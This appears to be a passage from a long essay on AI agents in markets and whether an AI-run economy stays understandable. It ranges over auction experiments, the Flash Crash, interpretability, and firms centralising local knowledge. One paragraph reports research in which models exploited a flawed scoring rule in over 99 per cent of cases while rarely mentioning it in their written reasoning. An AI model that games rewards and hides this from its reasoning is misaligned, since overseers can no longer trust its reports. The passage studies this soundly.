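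A price that is too high for this reason misleads buyers as a false report of a flooded mine would. They use less of the good, or switch to a poorer substitute, even though there is plenty of it. Suppose all four sellers in our example learn to ask 9. Only the buyer at 10 will pay that, so there is one sale. The total gain falls from 10 to 7 if the seller at 3 makes the sale, or to 1 if the seller at 9 does.

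#### Knowing too much

Erdogan and colleagues also ran double auctions with ten recent language models. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price at the same time. The auction then paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, and each pair traded if the bid was high enough. In one condition, the agents knew their own value or cost and how the buyers and the sellers ranked. In another, they knew everyone's exact value or cost.

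| Model | Share of possible gains when agents knew the rankings | When they knew exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The prices still matched nearly the right buyers and sellers. For the last two models, the matched pairs could have achieved more than 99 per cent of the possible gains if they had all traded. But agents that knew how much the other side could give up demanded most of it. If the buyers with values of 10 and 8 know that the sellers' costs are 3 and 5, they may bid 6 and 5.50, and sellers who know the buyers' values may ask 7 and 7.50. The bids and asks are in the right order, but every bid is below every ask, so nobody trades and the gain is zero.

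This supports Hayek's view that it can be useful for traders to know little about one another, and it resembles the field experiments in which spreading price information did harm. But the market had only one round, and sellers who missed a sale would probably ask for less the next day. More information helped in a harder task, in which two agents exchanged ten kinds of goods and good trades were difficult to find. Knowing the other side's exact values raised the gains for nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8 to 80.4 per cent of the maximum.

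#### Taking the first offer

Prices can't guide sellers unless buyers compare them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which AI agents ordered meals for customers from agents representing restaurants. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 restaurants. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest restaurant that offered particular dishes and one or two amenities, such as parking. When a perfect search tool showed the agents the three best matches, the best models came close to the ideal outcome. With an ordinary search tool they did worse, though most of the stronger models still did better than an imaginary buyer who chose the cheapest menu without checking the amenities.

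Longer lists of restaurants made the agents' choices worse. When the first search returned 100 restaurants instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they could see. Agents also chose the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed.

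If the rival proposals in that test were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first. The customer loses when a better offer arrives a few seconds after the agent has paid. Restaurants would then gain more by replying faster than by cutting prices, and low prices would no longer win cheaper producers the customers they ought to get. Models from several companies all tended to take the first offer. The agents in the simulation never learned from earlier purchases, and developers have since released much stronger models, so the size of the effect may well have changed.

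#### Mistakes in the same direction

AI agents' mistakes about what their users want distort prices more when the agents all make the same mistake. *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that these mistakes needn't distort prices if each buyer is a small part of the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Suppose 1,000 agents each misjudge what their user would pay by about $10, some too high and some too low. The average error is then likely to be around 30 cents. If the agents all run on the same model and it overestimates by $10, the average error is $10, and competition among sellers will not correct it.

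The errors of Gode and Sunder's programs were independent because each program drew its own random numbers. People's errors are less independent, as fashions and financial bubbles show. The errors of agents built on a handful of models may be even less independent, and a producer who saw the resulting prices could not tell a real change in what people want from an error shared by all the buyers.

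## Whether an economy can be explained when someone asks

A producer who can't explain a price can ask someone to investigate. Perhaps nobody understands today why AI buyers are overpaying for lithium, but an economist might work it out by next month. Understanding on demand means that someone who wanted a correct explanation could get one with a bearable amount of time and money, even if nobody has it now. This can remain possible when coverage falls, because coverage counts only the decisions that someone already understands. So a defender of AI could accept that engineers approve code they haven't read and still deny that the economy is becoming too complex for humans to understand.

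### The passenger on the tram

In *Science as a Vocation* (1919), the text of a 1917 lecture, the German sociologist Max Weber describes a tram passenger who has no idea what makes the tram move. The passenger doesn't need to know, so long as he can count on the tram. Weber thought that people in societies without modern technology knew far more about their own tools. Modern people, in his view, know or believe that they could find out how such things work whenever they wanted to. Nothing seems mysterious to them in principle, so they don't turn to magic.

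People can believe that somebody understands a thing when nobody does. The tram passenger believes that somebody could explain the motor to him, and he is right, because an engineer at the depot could do it in an afternoon. If no engineer understood the motor, the passenger would still believe this until he asked.

Weber's other example is money. He bet that any economists in the hall would almost all give different explanations of how money can buy more at some times and less at others. Most of those explanations would have been wrong or incomplete. So even in 1917 people could get better explanations of machines than of the economy.

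AI could end the condition Weber described if it made explanations too slow or expensive to get, or if it made decisions that nobody could understand even with unlimited time. In two episodes before today's AI systems, automated trading produced prices that nobody had intended. These episodes give some idea of how much an investigator can explain.

### A book about flies

In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91, Eisen writes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. The other cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

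Eisen noticed that the second price was 1.270589 times the first. The next day both sellers were asking nearly $2.8 million, and by evening the dearer copy had gone up to $3,536,675.57, which was again 1.270589 times the other price. He kept watching until he had worked out what both sellers' programs were doing. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Anyone can reproduce the first few prices from these two rules:

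| Seller | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| profnath | (first price seen) | $1,730,046 |
| bordeebook | 1,730,046 × 1.270589 | $2,198,177 |
| profnath | 2,198,177 × 0.9983 | $2,194,440 |
| bordeebook | 2,194,440 × 1.270589 | $2,788,232 |
| profnath | 2,788,232 × 0.9983 | $2,783,492 |
| bordeebook | 2,783,492 × 1.270589 | $3,536,674 |

The last figure is within two dollars of the price Eisen saw. Each full round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.26843, a rise of nearly 27 per cent. Ten rounds after bordeebook's first price of $2,198,177.95, its price should therefore be about $23.70 million. The actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97.

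Prices would take about 51 rounds to climb from those last levels back to the peak. If the spiral began at a similar level, it ran for about seven weeks before anyone at either firm noticed.

Whoever chose each multiplier could presumably have given a sensible reason for it. A seller who has the book may want to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have a copy and charged enough to cover buying one if it got an order. But apparently neither seller had considered that when one charges 0.9983 times the other's price, any markup above about 0.17 per cent by the other makes both prices rise without limit.

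Eisen needed only a web browser to find this out. The prices were public, two sellers caused all the price changes, and their pricing rules stayed the same for days. He could also check his explanation, because it predicted the next price to five significant digits. An AI agent that sets prices after reading the news and haggling with customers would have no fixed multiplier for him to find.

### The Flash Crash

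On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The main indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes, according to a joint staff report by the two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from about $40 to one cent and back in four minutes.

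The official account starts at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already nervous market. The E-mini is a futures contract, traded in Chicago, that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

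High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little overnight, bought some of these contracts at first, then began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Those figures imply that about 55,000 contracts changed hands in total. A program that sells 9 per cent of volume would sell about 5,000 more in response to those 14 seconds alone, even though the high-frequency traders wanted almost none of the contracts they were trading.

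By 2:45:28 buyers had fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of orders waiting, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover. Many individual shares were still in trouble, and within 20 minutes investors made more than 20,000 trades in them at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

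The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the full findings to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. For the preliminary report alone, the staff went through data on more than 19 billion shares and price quotes for over 7,800 securities on each exchange at every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). In the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), they also complained that nobody collected trading data in a standard or fully automated way.

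*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it, more than 15,000 accounts in all. It found that as prices moved, the 16 busiest intermediaries changed their holdings in the same pattern during the crash as on the earlier days. These high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000, and they sold about 2,000 shortly before the pause, while prices were still falling. This suggests that they neither started the crash nor did much to stop it. The study doesn't independently support the official account, because the regulators had relied partly on an early version of it.

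#### What nobody has settled

In 2015 the American government added another cause to its explanation of the 2010 flash crash when it charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with "spoofing". Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, in this case so that other traders think there are more sellers than there are. The CFTC later found that his orders had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

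In a draft paper, *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined all the orders millisecond by millisecond, including those that led to no trade. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no effect on what happened next, and they thought it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. In their view, the big sale and the nervous market were enough to explain it. They also found that reports of some trades reached the market later and later from about the moment the crash began, which the official account had missed. Once the delay passed 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and the recovery started straight afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues couldn't tell whether the delay was a cause or a side effect of the crash.

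Other explanations also remained possible. The exchange that runs the E-mini market contested the regulators' report (Fortune, 2016). *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, offers suggestive evidence of a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in line across markets. When a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention in January 2020, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

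After ten years, investigators knew in fine detail what had happened but still disagreed about what would have prevented it. Aldrich and colleagues say this is because nobody could rerun the afternoon, and analysts didn't have the trading programs' specifications and couldn't reproduce what the human traders had done. Nautilus compares modern markets to nuclear power plants, where parts interact in complicated ways and trouble spreads fast. If that is right, the event may have required several conditions at once, and the argument over which one was "the" cause might never end.

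### Opacity that time can cure

In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a particular time if that person doesn't then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing its result. He calls it essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all those elements.

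Ordinary opacity may last only until someone investigates. Eisen worked out the price of the fly book within days, and investigators explained much of the Flash Crash in about five months. The rest remains opaque partly because of secrecy, since each trading program belonged to a firm that could have shown it to investigators. A regulator with all those programs might have got much further, though the human traders had no program to hand over.

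A trained neural network, the system behind today's AI models, lies somewhere between the two kinds. It turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, using numbers, called weights, that were set during training. Its owner can see every weight, and a schoolchild could check any single step. But OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. Reading one each second, day and night, would take more than 5,500 years, compared with the 76 years that Haldane's investor would have spent on a CDO-squared.

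If all the weights are relevant, the network is essentially opaque to human beings. Humphreys's definition doesn't settle whether they all are, though, and people rarely need every weight to answer a question. Brunnermeier's test allows a much simpler account, as long as its answer holds up. Researchers have found such accounts for some questions. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) describes what happened inside one of Anthropic's models when it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer's rough size while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. The researchers warned that their method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that a person needed a few hours to make sense of the results even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Methods have probably improved since.

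Removing this kind of opacity takes a lot of work, and understanding on demand requires that the work be manageable. Suppose an explanation takes three hours of an expert's time and the coffee exporter's purchasing system makes 1,000 decisions a day. Explaining them all would keep 375 experts busy for eight hours a day. Explaining the two that a mill manager complains about would take one expert less than a day. So the exporter could lose nearly all its coverage and still have understanding on demand for the few purchases somebody cares about, as long as nobody asks about many at once.

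### Asking a machine and asking a person

In one respect AI systems are easier to investigate than people, because an investigator can rerun an AI system's decision but not a human buyer's. Suppose the exporter's system rejects a batch of beans and gives too much moisture as the reason. If the exporter has kept the same version of the system, its instructions and the data it saw, a technician can lower the moisture figure, leave everything else alone and repeat the decision 100 times, since such systems often vary a little from one run to the next. If the system accepts the beans in 95 runs, and had accepted them in only 5 with the original figure, then moisture mattered. Without examining the system's weights, the technician can tell the mill manager what would have changed the decision.

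The test can miss a cause if two factors matter only in combination and the technician doesn't think to change both. The exporter might also have deleted the old version, or might refuse to let outsiders use it, although some laws oblige firms to explain certain decisions to the people they affect. Most importantly, rerunning one system doesn't rerun the market around it. If thousands of agents are reacting to each other, as the trading programs were in 2010, an investigator would have to restart them all from the same point to learn what would have stopped a crash.

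People are also unreliable at explaining their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it could have had an effect. A human buyer who says she rejected the beans because of the smell could be just as wrong. So we shouldn't compare AI systems with people who always know why they acted.

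Other psychologists have defended self-reports. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately when they speak while working on a problem than when they explain themselves afterwards. Many AI models do something that looks similar when they write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Anyone with access can read this text, and if it faithfully recorded how the model reached its answer, it would be a better source than most human testimony.

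Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, first on their own and then with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

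The shoppers did no better, since none of them mentioned position. The models could use a hint without reasoning much about it, so their written steps may be more reliable on problems they can't solve without writing out steps. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that a reader could still learn a good deal from the written reasoning of most leading models, though not everything. Even so, a firm that keeps its AI agents' written reasoning can't assume that it shows why they made their decisions.

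Weber's passenger may know, or only believe, that he could get an explanation. A chatbot will explain almost any decision, fluently and within seconds. The passenger would then have more cause than ever to believe he could learn how things work whenever he liked, but that belief would be true less often. In one way this is worse than getting no answer, because people who get no answer at least know they are missing something.

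### Explanations that only another AI can check

Some explanations may be correct but too long or too difficult for a person to verify. Mathematicians already accept a few of these. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbours match, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could comfortably work through. Others could trust the result because people had written the program and understood what it was checking, and because they could write their own program and compare the answers.

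An AI system's explanation of why it changed suppliers would consist of claims about demand, contracts and rival firms, which no simple program can check. Another AI model would have to check them, and its judgement might be just as opaque.

Using a second AI model to check the first one's explanations helps less if both make the same mistakes. Suppose 10 out of every 100 explanations are wrong. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the first model's and it catches eight of the ten, two get through. If the checker shares the first model's mistake in five of the ten cases and catches four of the other five, six get through. People who can't follow the explanations would find it hard to tell which situation they were in, particularly if developers had trained both models on much the same text.

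Buyers could find out how often the checker is right by sampling cases where the truth is easy to establish. They could also ask for explanations that make predictions, as Eisen's did. If a system explains that it dropped a supplier because of late deliveries, a person can run the decision again with a better delivery record and see whether the system still drops the supplier. Buyers who test explanations this way don't have to follow every step or rely only on one machine's assessment of another. But nobody has an equivalent test for a whole economy of interacting agents.

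### Minds that resemble ours

To explain why a person did something, an investigator usually begins by imagining what she would have wanted in that person's place. In *The Facts of the Social Sciences* (1943), Hayek argued that the study of human action depends on this. His examples were tools, food, medicine, weapons and words, each defined by the purpose people think it serves rather than by a shared physical property. In his view, we recognise other people's purposes because we sort the world into the same classes, and so we interpret what they do by analogy with our own minds.

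Hayek thought the analogy applied widely. His knowledge of everyday manners would be of little use among the inhabitants of Tierra del Fuego, but he would still understand the use of a means to an end, and he would probably recognise an exchange or a gift.

How well people can understand an AI agent by comparing it to a person depends on the agent. Language models learned from human writing, and agents built on them handle discounts, excuses and late deliveries much as people do. A supplier negotiating with one can often predict its reply by asking what a human buyer would say. The algorithms in Dou and colleagues' simulated market learned by trial and error, not from human writing. Economists say that these algorithms "punish" one another, and the word helps predict when they will trade aggressively, but it doesn't imply that they feel cheated.

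Even with language models, the analogy may fit the words better than the process behind them. When Anthropic's researchers asked their model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1. A person would add that way and might naturally guess that the model did too, but the researchers saw a different process inside the network. People also misdescribe their own thinking, but listeners can often use their own experience to suspect a mistake. Most shoppers, for example, know that a display can influence them. Nobody can judge a model's account this way, because nobody has experienced being a neural network.

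Suppose a supplier's largest customer halves its orders without warning. If a person made the decision, the supplier would think of a quarrel, a shortage of cash or a cheaper rival, and one of these would probably be the reason. If an AI agent made it, the cause might be that the agent's developer released a new version overnight, which the supplier wouldn't discover by asking what she would have done in the agent's place. She could still learn it from the customer's records, if the customer kept them and let her look.

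## What local knowledge earns for the people who hold it

The supplier can ask for her customer's records, but he will probably show them only if he needs something from her. So people's knowledge may give them something to bargain with, as well as helping a market to coordinate.

Hayek wrote that nearly everyone has some advantage over everyone else, because each person has unique information that others can use only by leaving the decision to that person or making it with their "active coöperation". He was explaining why people on the spot should decide, but his remark also applies to incomes, since people can charge for cooperation that others need. The shipper in his example makes a living from knowing which steamers will sail half empty.

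People can earn money from knowledge they can't explain. A buyer who picks good suppliers but can't say how is hard to replace. If she managed to write her method down, more people would understand her purchases, but her employer could give the notes to someone cheaper. So bargaining power depends on what others can't get without you, which may be different from what you can explain.

### A café manager and her headquarters

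Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to this advantage if AI lets a firm's headquarters acquire what its local managers know. They assume "transformative" AI, which can do all the cognitive work that people can do. Their model comes from the property rights theory of the firm, which starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything that might happen. When a contract runs out, the owner of an asset decides what to do with it. In one of their examples, headquarters is the central office of a café chain and the managers each run a café. The model has three stages:

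1. The managers and headquarters agree on who will own the cafés.
2. Each of them puts effort into the business, such as mastering the neighbourhood's favourite dishes, which no contract can require.
3. The business earns money and they divide it.

Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented a simpler version at a workshop, with one manager and one headquarters. Suppose the two can earn $200,000 a year together, an invented figure. Each receives what they could earn alone (their fallback) plus half of whatever is left. A café is worth nothing without local knowledge, so neither has a fallback unless they hold both the café and the knowledge.

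| Who holds what | Manager's fallback | Headquarters' fallback | Manager gets | Headquarters gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager owns the café and has the knowledge | $120,000 | $0 | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| Headquarters owns the café, manager has the knowledge | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Headquarters has both | $0 | $120,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |

The manager's knowledge protects her even when she doesn't own the café, because headquarters can't run it without her. When headquarters has the knowledge too, her share falls from $100,000 to $40,000, even though the café earns as much as before.

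A fallback also gives her a reason to learn. Suppose mastering the local cooking would take her $7,000 worth of effort, and would add $10,000 to joint earnings and $6,000 to what she could earn alone. As the owner, she would receive half of each gain, or $8,000, so she would do it. If headquarters owned the café, she would receive only $5,000 and wouldn't, even though her learning would make the two of them $3,000 better off in total.

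Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove a general version of this for two managers. Their Proposition 2 states that if only the managers can hold the local knowledge, total surplus (earnings minus the cost of effort) is higher when they also own their cafés. Nobody receives the full return on their effort, so everyone tends to do too little, and owning the cafés would lead the managers to do more. Ownership would not make headquarters work harder, because it could do nothing with one manager's café even if the other manager cooperated.

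### When the knowledge can move

AI may let headquarters obtain a local manager's knowledge without the manager. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways this could happen: AI can digitise existing records, learn skills from recordings of people at work, and find patterns in data that no person could have found. They suggest that Walmart's head office in Bentonville can now use detailed sales data to know more than the local shopkeeper about which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream.

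Once the knowledge can move, the best arrangement depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs the cafés together. It is at least 1, and 1 means no gain. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the value of her effort that a manager could realise on her own, from 0 to 1. Proposition 1 states that with two managers, headquarters should own everything if

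λ > 1 + 3α

The 3 comes from how the model divides the earnings. The two managers and headquarters join the business one at a time, and each earns the average of what they add across every possible order. The managers can't work together without headquarters, so in the three of six orders where a given manager joins before headquarters, she adds only what she can do alone. In one order she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in two she joins last.

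Let v be the value of a little extra effort when a manager and headquarters run only her café. A manager who owns her café receives αv/2 from the orders in which she arrives before headquarters and v/6 from the one in which she arrives between the others. A manager who owns nothing receives nothing when she arrives before headquarters and λv/6 when she arrives between the others. The orders in which she arrives last are worth the same whether or not she owns the café. So if λ is above 1 + 3α, both managers and headquarters try harder when headquarters owns the cafés.

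But headquarters can keep track of only so many cafés. If there are N managers, all alike, and headquarters can process K of the cafés, Proposition 3 states that central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 10 cafés and α is 0.3. If headquarters can process 2 of them (K = 2), λ must exceed about 6.8, so coordination has to make effort almost seven times as valuable. The threshold falls to about 2.7 if headquarters can process 5 cafés, and to about 1.4 if it can process all 10. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K because it can take in hundreds of pages at once and find relevant facts in very large collections of data.

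Propositions 1 and 3 give only sufficient conditions for central ownership to be better. It is better above the threshold, but it may also be better below it if headquarters' own effort matters a great deal. So a threshold of 6.8 doesn't guarantee that the managers keep their cafés.

"Better" also refers to the total, not to the manager's income. She might gain if headquarters paid her a fair price for the café and for what she knows. But if headquarters learns the neighbourhood's tastes from the till, it may pay her nothing for that knowledge, and she will have little to withhold when she next asks for a raise.

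### Cookies and superstores

Some firms took decisions away from local managers long before today's AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain that used a computer system in the 1980s to tell each store when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide which items each store would stock and how many.

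Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the retail market in the 1970s and have more than 40 per cent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. Across the economy, firms that invest more in information technology tend to grow larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

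These figures fit the model, but they measure firm size, and a large chain can let its local managers decide a great deal. Only the two company histories show managers losing discretion, and neither shows what happened to their pay. Chains may also have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper supplies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends don't necessarily predict the effects of more powerful AI. Their example of AI running a business is Project Vend, in which one of Anthropic's models made the decisions for a small shop and did not make a profit.

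### Control without understanding, and with it

The model predicts that control will move to the centre, not that nobody will understand the business. At Mrs. Fields, someone had to work out the rules that the computer applied, and that person may have understood baking schedules across the whole chain better than anyone had before. Store managers no longer had a reason to understand their own part of the business, but the owners came to understand the firm better.

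People could lose the leverage their local knowledge gives them even if coverage, the share of decisions that someone understands, stayed complete. Suppose one company bought all ten businesses in the coffee chain, and a small team at its head office understood every decision. Coverage would still be 10 out of 10, but the mill manager and the roaster would no longer have that leverage.

But K is the number of cafés that headquarters can process, and a system can process a café's data even if no one at headquarters can explain its decisions. The owner would then have control without understanding. This makes little difference to the manager's income, because headquarters can do without her whether or not anyone there understands the decisions.

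### Reasons to doubt that control will move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider the objection that AI may never learn some kinds of knowledge, such as how to read a customer's expression or handle a rare emergency. They agree that people have advantages there today but think these will shrink, and they note that anyone who raises this objection is questioning their premise about how capable AI will be. They also consider that decisions could stay spread out among AI systems, because signals take time to travel and a machine on the spot can react faster. That would limit headquarters' control, but it wouldn't give the café manager bargaining power unless she controlled one of the machines.

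Laws are a more promising protection for her. Competition rules can keep firms from growing too large, and licensing rules may continue to require human doctors and pilots. People may also prefer a human judge or coach. In all these cases the person is needed even if a machine has the same knowledge.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, Goldfarb argues that AI could also move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. In a franchise, headquarters holds much of the know-how that is hard to write down, in marketing and supply chains, while local routines are often already in the franchise manual. If AI gave a restaurant owner that know-how, she might not need the franchise. He also notes that 40 per cent of American adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2024, and he expects it to spread widely, as the internet did.

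In the model, this would raise α. If headquarters can process all 10 cafés, raising α from 0.3 to 0.9 lifts the threshold for λ from about 1.4 to 2.1. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that headquarters' knowledge may move outwards, but they expect centralisation wherever coordination matters enough.

Even if Goldfarb is right, the restaurant owner's independence might not earn her much. Anyone else could buy the same expertise, so competitors could open next door and push her prices down. She would still profit from things they couldn't copy, such as a good location or loyal customers. Goldfarb expects the ability to spot business opportunities to become more important.

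### Workers who keep things to themselves

Most people don't own a business, but they can still withhold what they know. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, surveyed 1,039 American workers to see whether they would. Everyone watched a video about what AI can do at work. For a randomly chosen group, the video also explained that firms can train such systems on data from monitoring their staff. That group was more likely to say they would refuse extra monitoring or document less of their work. They were also 10 per cent more likely to accept a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring.

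These answers come from an online survey in a preliminary draft, so they don't show what people would do if an employer asked for a recording. But in the model that accompanies the survey, it is rational for workers to hold back knowledge, because a firm that has trained an AI system on it can pay them less later. If they hold back enough, output may fall so much that even the firm would have been better off promising not to use their data.

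The most popular remedy in the survey, supported by 70 per cent of those asked, was to let each worker sell their own data. Cullen and colleagues show that this can fail. Suppose two workers do the same job equally well, and recordings of either would be enough to train the system. Once one has sold her recordings, the other's add nothing, so each has little bargaining power on her own. If they owned the recordings jointly, they could refuse together, leaving the firm nothing to train on, so it would have to share the gains. In the model, collective ownership leaves both the workers and the firm better off than if there were no AI, although the model does not include the disagreements that any such group would have.

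This shows that Hayek's unique information is a fragile source of income. Even if no one else knows exactly what you know, you can't charge much for it if someone else's knowledge would do just as well.

### Skills and political influence

People have less reason to learn skills that earn them less, as with the manager who didn't learn the local cooking. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson describe a cycle in which less skilled people leave more decisions to the centre and then have even less reason to learn. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, by contrast, people learn less because good advice makes learning less necessary, even if they keep their job or business.

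Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect economic power to bring political power. Large firms can lobby more effectively, and those that run AI systems for search and news can influence what the public reads. Weaker unions would also reduce workers' influence. Education is associated with stable democracy, but they call AI's effect on civic life an open question. They say the political outcome will depend mainly on whether powerful organisations are accountable. Their argument overlaps with Kulveit and colleagues' idea of implicit alignment, in which systems serve people partly because they need them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add a mechanism, which is that the manager loses her influence when someone else can hold her knowledge.

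### An agent that bargains for you

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) is more optimistic. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's point that a polluter and a neighbour could strike a deal without regulation if bargaining were easy. It is usually too hard, because people have to find one another, negotiate and enforce the result. Krier proposes giving everyone an AI agent that knows their preferences and does this for them.

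The AI agent of a parent whose child has asthma could charge diesel trucks a high price to use the street, and each truck's agent would either pay or choose another route. If a factory's owner wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price. Today such residents often get nothing because organising them costs too much.

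The residents in these examples have a right that others want to buy, and the agent makes it easier to use. Krier calls the choice of who starts with which rights a constitutional one, and he notes that a poor farmer might sell the right to be free of pollution cheaply because he needs cash. The café manager's leverage, by contrast, came from knowledge that headquarters now has.

In the last row of the table, headquarters can earn $120,000 without her, so even a perfect agent could get her at most $80,000. When she owned the café and had the knowledge, she was sure of $120,000 even if negotiations failed. If headquarters has an equally good agent, she is probably back at $40,000. The more evenly skilled the agents are, the more the result depends on what each side could earn without the other.

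The agent might also improve her fallback. If it quickly found another employer willing to pay her $60,000, she would get that plus half of the remaining $20,000, or $70,000. But easier search helps only if some employer still needs her. Krier's proposal is more powerful when agents help people refuse together. If the two workers with interchangeable recordings had agents that could organise every worker in the trade, they might achieve the collective bargaining that Cullen and colleagues recommend, although a firm could still use recordings it already had.

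#### Unequal agents

Agents may also differ in quality, which seems to affect the prices people get. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on two trial versions of the office market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings. The company randomly gave people either Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more for the same item, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

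Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher initial asking prices. The stakes were small and all 69 participants worked for Anthropic, but in this market people gained more from having a better model than from telling it how to negotiate. They also had trouble noticing the difference between models, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Krier suggests publicly funded agents for people who can't afford one and expects competition to drive out bad ones, but competition works poorly if customers can't tell when their agent is bad.

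#### What the agent knows about you

To bargain well, an agent has to know the lowest wage its user would accept, how urgently she needs the money and what she is good at. Much of this is local knowledge in Hayek's sense, and until now it has mostly been in her head. Once she tells the agent, it exists as a profile that someone could copy. Krier therefore wants users to have complete privacy and control over their profiles, and he suggests cryptographic methods that would let agents bargain without revealing them. If those protections failed, an employer who got hold of her profile could offer her the lowest wage she would accept.

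## Correcting and accepting an economy one does not understand

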